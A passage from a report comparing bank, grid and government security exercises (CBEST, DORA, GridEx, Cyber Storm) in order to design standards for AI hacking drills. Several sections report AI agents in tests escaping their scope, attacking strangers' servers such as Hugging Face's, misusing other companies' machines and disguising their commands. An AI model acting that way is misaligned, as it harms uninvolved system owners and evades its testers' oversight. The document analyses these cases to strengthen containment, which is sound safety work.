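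The county reduced the charges to trespassing in October 2019 and dropped them before a trial planned for April, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*. The men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026. The settlement is not confidential and does not restrict what they can say about the case.

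DeMercurio and Wynn write that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. The settlement is embarrassing for the county, but it ended the lawsuit without a court decision, and nobody has ruled on whether Iowa's court system could authorise a break-in at a building that the sheriff claimed to control. The written permission is a strong answer to the burglary charge, but a weaker one to the sheriff's complaint that someone else had permitted an attack on his building without asking him.

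Two employees went to jail because of a disagreement between public bodies, which the client could have settled beforehand by also getting a county official's signature. If the sheriff had known about the test, he could have kept it secret from the deputies on duty, so it would still have measured how they responded to the alarm.

An AI drill on rented machines can have the same gap. The testing firm can permit an attack on its own virtual machines, but the cloud company owns the network underneath them. If the cloud company's security staff see the attack, a letter from the developer may not satisfy them, just as Coalfire's papers didn't satisfy the sheriff. The testing firm should get the cloud company's agreement in advance, along with the phone number of someone there who knows about the test. It can't rely on the agent to explain itself, whereas DeMercurio and Wynn could stop, show their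 papers and tell the deputies whom to call.

### CBEST and the people who know about the test

A conventional penetration test often examines one system in isolation. Real attackers combine weaknesses, for example by tricking an employee, finding a password in a shared folder and then moving through a poorly segmented network. Threat-led penetration testing tries to reproduce such an attack on a whole organisation, such as a bank. The testers copy the methods of attackers who plausibly threaten that bank and target its staff and procedures as well as its computers.

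The Bank of England launched its version, CBEST, in 2014. It wanted a "direct readout" of whether a firm could withstand the attacks most dangerous to financial stability, according to ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*. Professional Security reported that CBEST also introduced what the Bank called the first accreditation standards for commercial cyber-intelligence companies.

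The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* gives three occasions for a test. Regulators may request one as part of their normal supervision or after an incident, or a firm may ask for one itself. The Bank describes CBEST as "regulator-led". A bank may have no specific legal duty to take part, but it would probably find it hard to refuse its supervisor.

Four parties run the test: the regulator, a control group inside the bank, a company that gathers intelligence on likely attackers, and a company that carries out the attack. No one else at the bank is supposed to know about it, including the security staff who defend the network. The control group gives the test a code name unrelated to the bank's name, and must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects that anyone else has found out.

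The control group consists of a few senior people at the top of the bank's chain for escalating security incidents. This solves much of the deconfliction problem. A security analyst who sees an intrusion reports it upwards as usual, and the report reaches somebody who knows whether the intrusion is part of the test. The bank can keep the test secret from its defenders and still stop them from calling the police about it. An AI developer could likewise put someone from its cyber tests at the top of its own incident chain. With that arrangement, the alarms at OpenAI in June and July 2026 might have reached a person who understood both the tests and the danger.

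### From the first letter to the final attack plan

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to carry out tests that follow much the same steps as CBEST, but with stricter deadlines.

The first step, preparation, begins in the EU when the authority responsible for the tests notifies the bank that it must carry one out. Within three months, the bank submits a project plan, the contact details of the person who will lead its control team, the communication channels and a code name. Within six months of the notification, it submits a scope document, which its board must approve. The authority then checks and approves the document.

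The scope document lists every critical or important function of the bank, including those the test will leave out, and gives the reason for each choice. For each function in scope, it identifies the computer systems behind it, any outside company that runs them, and the "flags" the testers should try to reach. A bank that wants to leave out its weakest system has to explain this to its supervisor. AI testers usually write down what an agent may attack. They could also list the systems they don't want it to reach by accident and record why they believe it can't.

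The control team also assesses what could go wrong, such as corrupted data, an escalating crisis or systems that are not fully restored afterwards, and must consider the effects on third parties as well as on the bank. In CBEST, the bank must confirm to the regulator that suitable contracts are in place before the test can move past the supplier hiring stage.

An outside company then gathers threat intelligence, typically for about four weeks in European tests and ten in CBEST. It studies what an attacker could learn about the bank from leaked passwords, job adverts or employees' posts, and which criminals, states or insiders might want to attack it. In EU tests, its report must also list domains that people could mistake for the bank's own. AI testers could ask an outside firm to make the same kind of list for a fictional target, since Irregular checked its invented company name and still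 missed a real domain.

The control team leader then chooses at least three attack scenarios. For a bank, these might involve criminals redirecting payments, a foreign state trying to shut the bank down, and an employee copying customer records. At most one scenario may be based on a speculative future threat instead of current intelligence.

If the intelligence company finds a serious weakness during a CBEST test, it must tell the control group at once. The bank can repair the weakness immediately, and the testers can later simulate it so that the repair does not put them at a disadvantage. When an agent finds a dangerous flaw in real software, AI testers could likewise report it at once and keep the old version on the closed range, so there is little reason to delay a repair for the sake of the score.

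The testers turn the scenarios into an attack plan. Under the EU rules, the plan must set out which techniques they may use, which are forbidden, how far they may go in deceiving staff, and the route they expect to take to each flag. The control team and the authority must both approve it. The control team leader and the authority's test managers must approve any later changes to the targets or timetable.

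### The covert attack

The EU rules require the attack to last at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England suggests about 14 weeks for its penetration-testing phase, but this includes planning and review. In both schemes, testers attack live production systems. The EU rules acknowledge that these attacks can crash critical systems or lose and expose data.

The testers must report to the control team and the authority at least once a week in the EU, and usually do so in CBEST. If an employee notices the attack, the EU control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, which the authority must approve.

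Testers who get stuck can receive help, known as a leg-up. If employees of the imaginary bank ignore every fake email for five weeks, the control team can give the testers an ordinary employee's account so they can find out how well the bank would cope with an attacker who had got past its staff. The final report must list every leg-up so that readers can tell which parts of the attack the testers managed alone.

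AI testers should copy this practice. Two of Anthropic's models attacked strangers' systems after they had trouble reaching their simulated targets. Software could watch for an agent that has made no progress for a set number of steps, then offer it the next password or end the run. Testers would score the assisted steps separately. This would have done little to stop OpenAI's agents, which already had their flags, but it would remove one common reason that agents leave the scope of a test.

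The bank itself can stop the test. In CBEST, the control group can temporarily halt the test at any time if somebody raises concerns about actual or potential damage. In the EU, the control team leader can suspend the test under exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or important services at the bank, its suppliers, its counterparties or elsewhere in the financial sector. If the test can't continue in secret, the authority may let the attackers and defenders finish it together as a last resort.

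The British wording is better for AI drills because it sets a lower threshold. A person on call can easily tell whether somebody has raised a concern, but may hesitate to declare the circumstances exceptional. The OpenAI staff who let the June run continue would probably have said that nothing exceptional was happening.

Some attacks are too harmful to carry out even with consent, so a CBEST test may leave out attacks that flood a service with traffic. For a destructive attack, the control group can let the testers reach the point where they could launch it, then make them stop. This relies on trusting the testers to stop, so with an AI agent, the range would have to end the run automatically at that point.

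### Replay, closure and the supervisor's files

After the attack ends, the control team leader tells the defenders that it was a test. Under the EU rules, the testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders then write their own, which describes the attack step by step and includes the log entries for whatever they detected. Both sides must also replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end, and try out defences against the weaknesses it exposed.

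The replay compares two independent records of the same events. If the testers copied a database and the defenders' logs don't show it, the bank learns that its logging failed. AI testers often have only the transcript produced by the agent's own harness. A separate record from the network would let them make the same comparison, which matters because some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands.

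In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time. A similar estimate would make an AI system's score easier to interpret, especially when the agent was still making progress as its budget ran out. Because this estimate would be an expert's guess, the report should keep it separate from the measured result.

After the EU authority confirms that the two reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to send it a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The plan gives the cause of each weakness, who is responsible for fixing it and the risk of not fixing it. The authority then issues an attestation, a certificate that records the dates of the test, the functions it covered and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. The attestation is meant to help authorities in other EU countries accept the same test.

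CBEST has no pass mark. The supervisors review the repair plan and follow its progress for six to 12 months or longer. They receive all the main reports, but the bank first removes personal information and technical details such as server names, which the supervisors don't need and a thief could use.

| | CBEST | EU tests under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At the regulators' request, at the firm's own request, or after an incident | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
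| Length of attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Who knows | Control group, regulators and the two hired companies | Control team, board, authority, testers and intelligence company |
| Who can halt it | Control group, at any time | Control team leader, in exceptional circumstances |
| What the supervisor receives | Scope, intelligence and test reports, capability assessments, repair plan | Scope, intelligence report, attack plan, both sides' reports, summary, repair plan |

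The process is slow. The Bank of England's suggested phases add up to 34 weeks, and the average project takes nine to 12 months. An EU bank that spent six months on the scope, four weeks on intelligence, the minimum 12 weeks on the attack, ten on the replay and eight on the final reports would need about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority takes to approve documents. That is too long for AI tests that take days, but an outside reviewer could approve a standard test network once and require an automatic check before each run.

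### Who may attack a bank

The EU sets out in detail who may carry out these attacks. DORA's Article 27 requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability", as quoted in Springlex's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022). Under the detailed rules, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their company must supply five references. The intelligence company must meet similar but lighter requirements. In AI drills, such requirements, like the military's certificates for red teams, would suit the people who run the test better than the agent.

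Both companies also need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. This would be a useful condition for AI testing firms, because if a stray agent damaged someone's server, the owner could claim against an insurer instead of a small company that might not be able to pay. The insurer would also have a financial reason to ask how the firm isolates its machines.

In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire a team that doesn't meet these criteria, if it records how it will reduce the extra risk. With the authority's approval, it may also use its own employees if they have worked for the bank or its group for at least a year. Every third test must still use outside testers. CBEST always uses outside companies, which must hold an accreditation and employ people who have passed exams set by CREST, an industry body for security testers. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers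 between assessments so that they don't face the same methods each time.

CBEST also makes the client and the testers report on each other. A bank must report testers who manipulate the process or use unqualified staff. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank has warned its defenders, kept vulnerable systems out of scope or pressed for a favourable report. AI testing firms depend on a handful of developers for their income, so they face at least as much pressure as CBEST testers. They could adopt the same duty by contract, but they would need somebody to report to, because no AI regulator has the Bank of England's role.

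### What the tests have found

The most recent published results come from the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, a joint report by the British financial regulators from January 2026. It covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

That number counts individual steps in an attack, some as minor as collecting employees' names and email addresses, so it sounds worse than it is. The regulators don't say how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether the 13 firms did better than earlier ones.

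Testers found computers without the latest security updates, weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Several kinds of monitoring were too poorly adjusted to detect the early stages of an attack or the removal of data. Some networks had too few internal barriers, including between development systems and those that serve customers.

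These large financial firms have security teams and demanding supervisors, but they had the kind of basic flaws that let stray agents in during 2026. A tester therefore shouldn't count on a third party's defences to stop an agent that escapes.

The firms rated their own use of threat intelligence more highly, and on average they exceeded their targets in all four areas of the assessment. The hired intelligence companies review these scores, but the regulators describe them as self-assessed. The scores deserve less weight than the results of the attacks, though both can be accurate, since a bank can understand the threats it faces and still store passwords in a spreadsheet.

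A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with automated checks of their defences. This seems right, since a bank can introduce a new weakness the day after the testers leave. The tests still reveal problems that discussion would miss. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts them with the American focus on tabletop exercises, in which a manager can say that the helpdesk always verifies callers without anyone calling to check.

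The regulators publish the findings without naming the firms, so that others can learn from them. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) gives this as its purpose. An annual report on AI drills could likewise count escapes, near-misses and their causes. Anonymity would be harder with only a few frontier developers, but Irregular's customers have already shown that several companies can share one fault. A report could describe such a fault without naming the developer whose model exploited it.

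According to UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability*, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a related scheme that opened threat-led testing to more firms in 2024. It is particularly interested in attacks that disrupt many firms at once and leave little time to respond. A human team could imitate such an attacker, but if the Bank let an actual AI agent attack live banking systems, it would need much stronger technical limits than the current contracts provide.

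### How a voluntary framework became law

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework for threat-led tests, in 2018. According to DORA TLPT, an unsigned website about the European rules, the bank modelled the framework on CBEST, and national central banks could choose whether to adopt it. The site gives a total of more than 100 tests over the following six years, but this figure needs better evidence.

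The European Commission proposed DORA in 2020. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2022, according to European Sources Online, and the act was signed that December. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). Article 26 requires firms selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years.

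The duty to test applies mainly to large institutions. Authorities start with systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, the biggest trading venues and insurers, and the companies that settle trades. They can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test, and they can select other kinds of firm, such as crypto companies, whose risks justify one.

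The Commission adopted the detailed rules in February 2025. It took almost all of the roles, phases and method from TIBER-EU, and gave experience with that framework as the reason for several requirements, including the 12-week minimum. Lawmakers could draw on what central banks and testers had already learned about how long a realistic attack takes and how much authority the control team's leader needs.

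TIBER-EU also remained useful, because it explains how to carry out the tests the law requires. The ECB updated it that same month to match the new rules, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) notes that authorities are still only encouraged to adopt it. The ECB then chose it for the compulsory tests of the large banks it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU* reports that the ECB had argued it would be difficult to run a test from the legal rules alone.

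This history is encouraging for drafting a standard for AI drills, because a well-tested voluntary text can save lawmakers years of work. It is weaker evidence that a voluntary standard is enough on its own. TIBER-EU was optional for the central banks that adopted it, but a commercial bank invited to take part by its central bank had more reason to agree than an AI developer has to follow a NIST guide. Banks need licences, and their supervisors can already demand information and repairs. No US agency has comparable power over the companies that train AI models.

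The history also does not show that the tests make banks safer. No published study compares tested banks with similar untested ones. CBEST tests still found basic weaknesses after more than ten years, though the banks might have been worse off without them. A law that requires a test every three years ensures that banks are checked for weaknesses, but whether their security improves depends on whether they fix what the test finds.

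CBEST started four years before TIBER-EU was published, and the legal duty began to apply seven years after publication. Methods for attacking banks changed over that time, but the basic arrangement of attackers, unsuspecting defenders and a small control team remained useful. This is some evidence that rules about people's roles can last longer than rules about technical settings.

### Consent and the stranger's server

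A bank agrees to attacks on its own systems. Its board approves the scope, its suppliers can join the control team, and the testers promise to stay within it. If something breaks, the bank bears most of the damage, a risk it accepted to learn about its weaknesses. An AI agent that leaves a drill affects people who never accepted that risk and get nothing in return.

The control team works because it sits inside the target organisation, where it hears about every alarm and can call off the attack. A company that an AI agent reaches by mistake has nobody who can do this.

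Banks hide the test from their defenders so that they can measure an honest response, and tell them afterwards. An AI drill is not supposed to measure a stranger's response, so testers have no reason to hide the drill from the stranger, even for a day.

Cleaning up is also harder. A bank's testers have permission to re-enter its systems to remove a backdoor they left. A testing firm that did the same on a stranger's server would be entering it a second time without permission. Instead, the firm has to tell the owner exactly what the agent did, hand over the files and addresses involved, and offer to pay for help.

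Some companies might agree to a limited role in advance. A code-sharing site could give testing firms an emergency contact and a faster way to take down an agent's accounts. It might also offer a closed copy of its service for them to attack. But the site could not consent on behalf of the programmers who use it, just as the Iowa Judicial Branch could not settle the matter with the sheriff by signing a contract with Coalfire.

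## Exercises for electricity and other critical infrastructure

The largest critical-infrastructure exercises in North America use scripted attacks, because a mistake during a real attack on the live power grid could black out a city. Organisers send participants messages describing the invented attack, and participants practise their response. The electricity industry does this in GridEx, and CISA does it for many industries at once in Cyber Storm. In 2024 CISA also tried the format with AI developers. A scripted attack can't reach servers outside the exercise, but organisers learn little from it about how well a model can hack.

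### How GridEx works

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. NERC launched the GridEx exercise in 2011, and its information-sharing arm, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), now hosts the exercise every two years. According to Security Magazine, NERC designed the first scenario after observing Stuxnet, a computer worm originally aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities. Later editions added physical attacks.

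Players take part from their normal workplaces. According to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025), they receive a sequence of "injects", messages describing the latest events in the scenario, and respond by following their own procedures and exchanging simulated reports. A control cell near Washington manages and monitors the exercise and gathers the lessons.

The injects come from a master list of scenario events. On the first morning, operators in a control room might hear at 10:15 that a guard has reported gunfire at a substation. At 10:40, an exercise controller might tell them that their outage-reporting software has failed, so they have to phone neighbouring companies instead. The real substation and software keep working throughout.

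Each organisation adapts the common scenario to its own equipment. *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) describes how this worked at PJM, which operates the grid in part of the eastern United States. PJM's scenario began with wildfires and a heatwave, followed by a foreign state's attacks on substations and computers. PJM asked every participating organisation to write one to three injects (events introduced during the drill).

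| Date in 2025 | Step in PJM's preparation |
|---|---|
| 29 May | First meeting with grid companies, power producers and state agencies |
| 30 June | Organisations confirm how they will take part |
| July and August | PJM discusses each organisation's injects with it |
| 4 September | Snapshot for the grid simulation |
| 5 September | Deadline for injects |
| 30 September | Freeze on injects |
| 16 October | Walk-through of the scenario |
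| 3 and 10 November | Tests of phones and notifications |
| 18–19 November | Exercise, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. |

The freeze gives planners seven weeks to look for mistakes and contradictions in a script that will no longer change. Teams testing AI agents can also freeze their network settings and prompts, but they cannot check the agent's commands in advance because it chooses them during the run.

PJM also requires operators who want training credit to be fully dedicated to the exercise, so someone else has to run the real grid. This is sensible, because an operator handling two sets of alarms could easily respond to the wrong one. The credit, up to about 16 hours, gives operators a reason to join a voluntary exercise.

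Organisers of such exercises usually begin and end every message with words such as "this is an exercise", and agree on a different phrase for a real emergency. Without the label, a neighbouring control room might act on a simulated report of a destroyed transformer.

An AI tester could label an agent's traffic too, by sending it all from an address whose public registration names the testing firm and gives an emergency phone number. The gateway would have to add the label, so that the agent can't remove it and is less likely to notice that it is being tested. But the label would work only for traffic that went through the gateway. OpenAI's agents misused other companies' machines, and attacks from those machines would have carried no label.

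NERC publishes a report after each exercise but keeps much of the other material private. The session for senior executives is by invitation only, and PJM restricted the circulation of even its planning slides. NERC's *GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) explains that NERC encouraged participants to identify their own lessons and share them with it. A utility that did badly could presumably choose to share very little. This confidentiality makes it easier to recruit companies, but outsiders learn about the industry's common problems and almost nothing about which companies have them.

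### What the 2025 exercise found

More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). Part of that increase was a recovery, because registrations had fallen for a second consecutive time in 2023, to 252 organisations, the fewest in a decade (RTO Insider, *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*).

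The number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part rose by 70%. E-ISAC had made two easier formats for them, which the security chief of a North Dakota power cooperative describes in *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025). "GridEx-in-a-Box" contains two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber, and a small team can pick the ready-made injects that fit its systems. The other format is a tabletop exercise on slides with notes for the facilitator.

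A similar ready-made exercise would suit small AI testing firms, which may have nobody free to write a scenario. One inject could be a report of an unexpected outside connection, and the next could be an email from a stranger whose server is under attack. The firm would learn in an afternoon whether anyone reads the mailbox that receives such emails.

APPA reports that NERC released its report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, about three and a half months after the exercise. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces three of the report's recommendations. Military bases and the power industry should develop a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity the bases need and what threatens it. The regional coordinators who oversee the grid should improve their communications with the council of utility chief executives that deals with the government in an emergency. The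 US and Canadian governments should work with the industry to identify technology that can legally be used to deal with drones, and clarify what government help is available.

In the drone scenario, several drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. Participants said different agencies gave them different guidance on which laws applied. A NERC spokeswoman told Utility Dive that utilities can detect drones but can engage with them only after they have safely landed, "which is often too late". US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brought one down could face penalties.

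This finding shows that an exercise without real attacks can reveal gaps in permission. Better radar would not have revealed that a company lacked permission to act on what the radar detected. For AI testers, a tabletop exercise that includes a lawyer would probably lead participants to ask who may remove a backdoor from someone else's server long before they need the answer.

### Cyber Storm

CISA's Cyber Storm exercises, held every two years, cover many industries at once. Congress mandated the series, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*. The first exercise had 500 participants. The ninth, in April 2024, had more than 2,200, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*, and about 100 planners gathered at CISA's headquarters for it.

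The 2024 scenario began with an intrusion into networks modelled on those of food and agriculture companies. Deliveries from factories to shops slowed, supermarkets could not process payments, and press reports added to the public's confusion. Participants had to regain control of their systems, deal with exposed data and reassure customers, so lawyers and press officers took part alongside IT managers. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, which reprints a CISA announcement, stresses that the exercise never touches live systems.

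The attack hit cloud services, which work under a "shared responsibility model" in which the provider secures some parts of the system and the customer secures the others. An attacker can benefit if each believes the other is securing a particular part. Anthropic and Irregular had much the same problem with the test machines that both believed were offline. They could have found it in a tabletop exercise if the facilitator had asked who had checked the connection, and when.

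CISA published its after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), about five months after the exercise. The report is labelled TLP:CLEAR, the level of the Traffic Light Protocol that lets anyone pass information on. Stricter levels limit a document to a community, an organisation or named recipients. AI testers could use the same labels to share stolen credentials only with the victim and publish the general lesson.

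There is little evidence that Cyber Storm improves security. CISA quotes a state official who said it had improved the agency's position tenfold, but the official gave no measurement, and CISA, which organises the exercise, chose to quote satisfied participants. Another participant made the more modest and believable claim that the exercise showed where departments needed to coordinate better. CISA planned the tenth edition for autumn 2026 with 2,000 participants, and lists risks from AI among the threats that make it necessary.

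### A binding duty beside a voluntary exercise

GridEx is voluntary, but many utilities are legally required to test their plans for responding to a cyber incident. CIP-008, one of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, requires these tests, which Graham says must happen at least once every 15 calendar months. A related standard, CIP-003, sets the interval at 36 months for systems whose failure would do less damage to the grid.

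Under CIP-008, a utility can test its incident response plan by responding to a real reportable incident, by holding a paper drill or tabletop exercise about one, or by holding an operational exercise in which staff carry out their tasks. Within 90 days after the test, it must record what it learned, even if that was nothing, update the plan, and tell the people with a role in it about the changes. GridEx can therefore count as the test if the utility uses its plan and keeps the records.

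GridEx alone isn't frequent enough, however. A utility that counted the November 2025 exercise as its test would have to test again by the end of February 2027, but the next GridEx isn't due until later that year. Graham suggests using the boxed exercise and the tabletop in the years between. The law sets the minimum, and the voluntary programme provides a scenario and hundreds of other organisations to practise with, which a utility would struggle to arrange alone.

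The arrangement depends on separating the people who run the exercise from those who issue penalties. Ball (2025) explains in *Testimony of Michael Ball* that E-ISAC is organisationally isolated from NERC's enforcement programme so that companies will share information voluntarily. Ball heads E-ISAC and has an interest in defending the arrangement, but his reasoning is sound, because an engineer who expects a fine for admitting that an alarm went unanswered will be tempted to leave it out. E-ISAC also accepts anonymous information and has staff on watch around the clock for its more than 1,900 member and partner organisations.

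AI developers will need the same assurance if agencies want them to report near-misses. If California or Congress later gives an agency the power to punish unsafe tests, a different office should collect the voluntary reports. Victims would still need prompt notice that identifies the company.

An organisation with a response plan can still run into trouble if it hasn't tested the plan. After hackers broke into a US federal agency through a known flaw, CISA found that the agency's response plans were outdated and untested, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*. The lack of clear procedures delayed outside help. This is only one case, and the agency had also failed to install the update that would have fixed the flaw, but a cheap exercise could have revealed the problems with its plans.

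For AI drills, 15 months would be far too long. A developer that last rehearsed in April 2025, when no model could finish The Last Ones, would still have met that deadline in July 2026. A better rule would require a rehearsal before the first test of each substantially stronger model and set a maximum interval between rehearsals.

A paper drill, in which staff talk through a shutdown, can reveal that nobody knows who may order it. But at least some of an AI tester's rehearsals should be stand-down drills with harmless agents on the real testing system.

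### CISA's exercises with AI developers

AI companies and government agencies had practiced together for AI security incidents before the break-ins of 2026. In June 2024, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with private companies, ran what CISA called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on such incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to discuss a simulated incident involving an AI system.

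The second exercise took place that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. It had about 150 participants and a more specific scenario, an incident affecting an AI system in the financial sector. The scenario made sense because a bank, its AI supplier and its regulators could each have a different part of the information needed to understand such an incident.

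The main result was the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. It gives companies checklists of what to tell CISA about an incident or vulnerability, such as how they noticed it and which AI system it affected, and describes what CISA will do with the information. The playbook is voluntary and points companies to the legal protections in the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. If Congress lets that law lapse, companies' lawyers will have good reason to hesitate about sharing such details.

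The playbook deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model or stealing data through it. In the summer of 2026, the reverse happened, and a developer's own agents attacked other people's systems. A company could still have used many items on the checklist, but the playbook did not prepare anyone to ask whether an intruder might be their own test. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.

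There is no public record of a third JCDC exercise of this kind in 2025 or 2026, though CISA may have held one privately. CISA's newest programme has a wider audience. On 13 October 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was about to launch tabletop exercises to help infrastructure operators isolate compromised systems and restore essential services, but he gave no date, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. He wants each operator to identify its most important systems and the minimum level of service it must maintain in a crisis.

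A frontier developer would also benefit from knowing whether disconnecting its research network would take down the product that customers use. If it would, the person on call will be reluctant to disconnect it at night because of one alarm. A company that has separated the two can stop a test early without interrupting service, even if it later finds that nothing was wrong.

The next exercise with AI developers should cover a stray agent and include someone from outside the industry to play the victim. CISA could base it closely on the attack on Hugging Face. The players at the AI company would see only a series of faults in an internal service, while the victim would see an intruder and a server name it didn't recognise. The facilitator would time how long the two sides took to find each other.

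### What a scripted exercise can't measure

In any scripted exercise, the planners decide what the attacker can do. If they assume that an agent needs a week to spread through a company, the players may conclude that meeting once a day is enough. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's servers. Planners can take such figures from real incidents and closed ranges, but the exercise cannot produce them, so it cannot replace testing the model.

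Planners can also make the script too easy for themselves. PJM's participants write some of their own injects, and a manager who knows that the backup phones don't work has little reason to write an inject that requires them. Banks in Britain and the EU need their supervisor's approval for the scope of a test attack, which makes it harder to leave out the weakest system. In an AI tabletop, each company could let another participant write one of its injects.

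The timing is a further limitation. GridEx participants know the date months ahead, and PJM tested their phones and notifications in the two weeks before. This is reasonable when hundreds of organisations have to take part together, but the preparation fixes some of the faults that a surprise exercise would reveal. PJM's part of the exercise also ran during office hours on a Tuesday and a Wednesday, whereas the alarm that finally led OpenAI to suspect its own agents went off at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California.

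An AI tester can easily fix this by making a short, unannounced call to the people responsible for stopping a run, at an hour when they are probably asleep. The tester should record a wrong phone number as a finding, even if somebody corrects it the same day.

### Whether anyone acts on the lessons

After the 2023 GridEx, Manny Cancel, then head of E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons are useless unless people act on them, according to Daily Energy Insider. He said E-ISAC was preparing an action plan and that several participants had already started on some of the recommendations.

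The best example of follow-up is the industry's Cyber Mutual Assistance programme, through which utilities help one another restore critical computer systems after an attack. The industry designed it in response to earlier GridEx exercises, and by the 2019 exercise it covered companies serving about 80% of US electricity customers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*. That figure comes from the utilities' own trade association, and it doesn't measure how quickly the programme could restore a damaged control system.

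The record on communications is less clear. Ball told Congress that earlier GridEx reports had prompted a thorough review of the council's emergency procedures, which produced recommendations and tools. NERC flagged communication and coordination in its report on the 2023 exercise, and in its report on the 2025 exercise it again called for better communications between the council and the regional coordinators. The first fixes may have been inadequate, or a harder scenario may have exposed a different weakness. Outsiders cannot tell which without a measure common to both exercises, such as the time it took to reach the right person.

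Recommendations about the exercise itself are the easiest to verify. Participants in 2023 asked for easier access and more Canadian participants, and the formats and attendance changed in 2025. These changes are real follow-up, but attending more exercises does not necessarily make a utility better at restoring power.

In May 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA lacked a formal way to document and track best practices, lessons and corrective actions. FEMA's parent department agreed and introduced a system for resolving issues, with deadlines for after-action reports. According to Legis1, a later report by the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers might want to examine whether these changes work well enough. The results of the national exercises are not public, so outsiders have little chance of checking.

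Ball also testified that no cyberattack is known to have cut off electricity to customers in North America. GridEx may have contributed to this record, but the mandatory standards, attackers' choices and luck could explain it equally well. Comparing utilities that take part with similar ones that don't would not easily show whether GridEx helped, because companies that volunteer for exercises probably already take security more seriously.

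An AI tester can get better evidence of whether a fix worked by recreating the situation in which the failure happened. Suppose its staff let a run continue after a real alarm, and the company then requires staff to pause the run when this happens. A few months later, somebody should send the on-call staff a similar alarm from a harmless test, without warning, and see whether they pause the run.

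## What the cases settle and leave open for an AI drill standard

The exercises differ in who agrees to the attack and who can call it off.

| Exercise | Who authorises it | Targets | Who knows | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests at Irregular | Developer, by contract | Simulated, with real companies in reach by mistake | Developer and Irregular | Either company |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | OpenAI | Simulated, until agents escaped | OpenAI staff | OpenAI staff on call |
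| AISI's July test | AISI | Simulated, with open internet access | AISI staff | AISI |
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, after legal review | Real military networks, simulated power grid | Planners and lawyers, few participants | Organisers |
| Locked Shields | NATO's cyber centre | Purpose-built range | Everyone taking part | Control team |
| DARPA's contests | DARPA | Copies of software | Everyone taking part | Organisers |
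| Penetration test | Owner of the system | Real | People the owner chooses | Owner or testers |
| Bank tests (CBEST, DORA) | Bank and its supervisor | Real | Control team, supervisor, hired companies | Control team |
| GridEx, Cyber Storm | Each organisation that joins | Attacks described in messages | Everyone taking part | Exercise controllers |

They also differ in what happens after a mishap.

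| Exercise | Who learns of a mishap, and when | What the public sees | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests at Irregular | Victims; in Anthropic's case three days after discovery and about three months after the first break-in | Developers' accounts, Irregular's post-mortem | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Hugging Face, a week after it had ended the attack itself | Company report, outside investigation | Voluntary |
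| AISI's July test | GitHub within a week, OpenAI after six days | Account a week after the alarm | Voluntary |
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Affected commands, with help from ten days after the end | Declassified records, years later | Military order |
| Locked Shields | Participants | Rankings, general lessons | Voluntary |
| DARPA's contests | Maintainers of software with real flaws | Results | Voluntary |
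| Penetration test | Owner, as the contract provides | Usually nothing | Contract |
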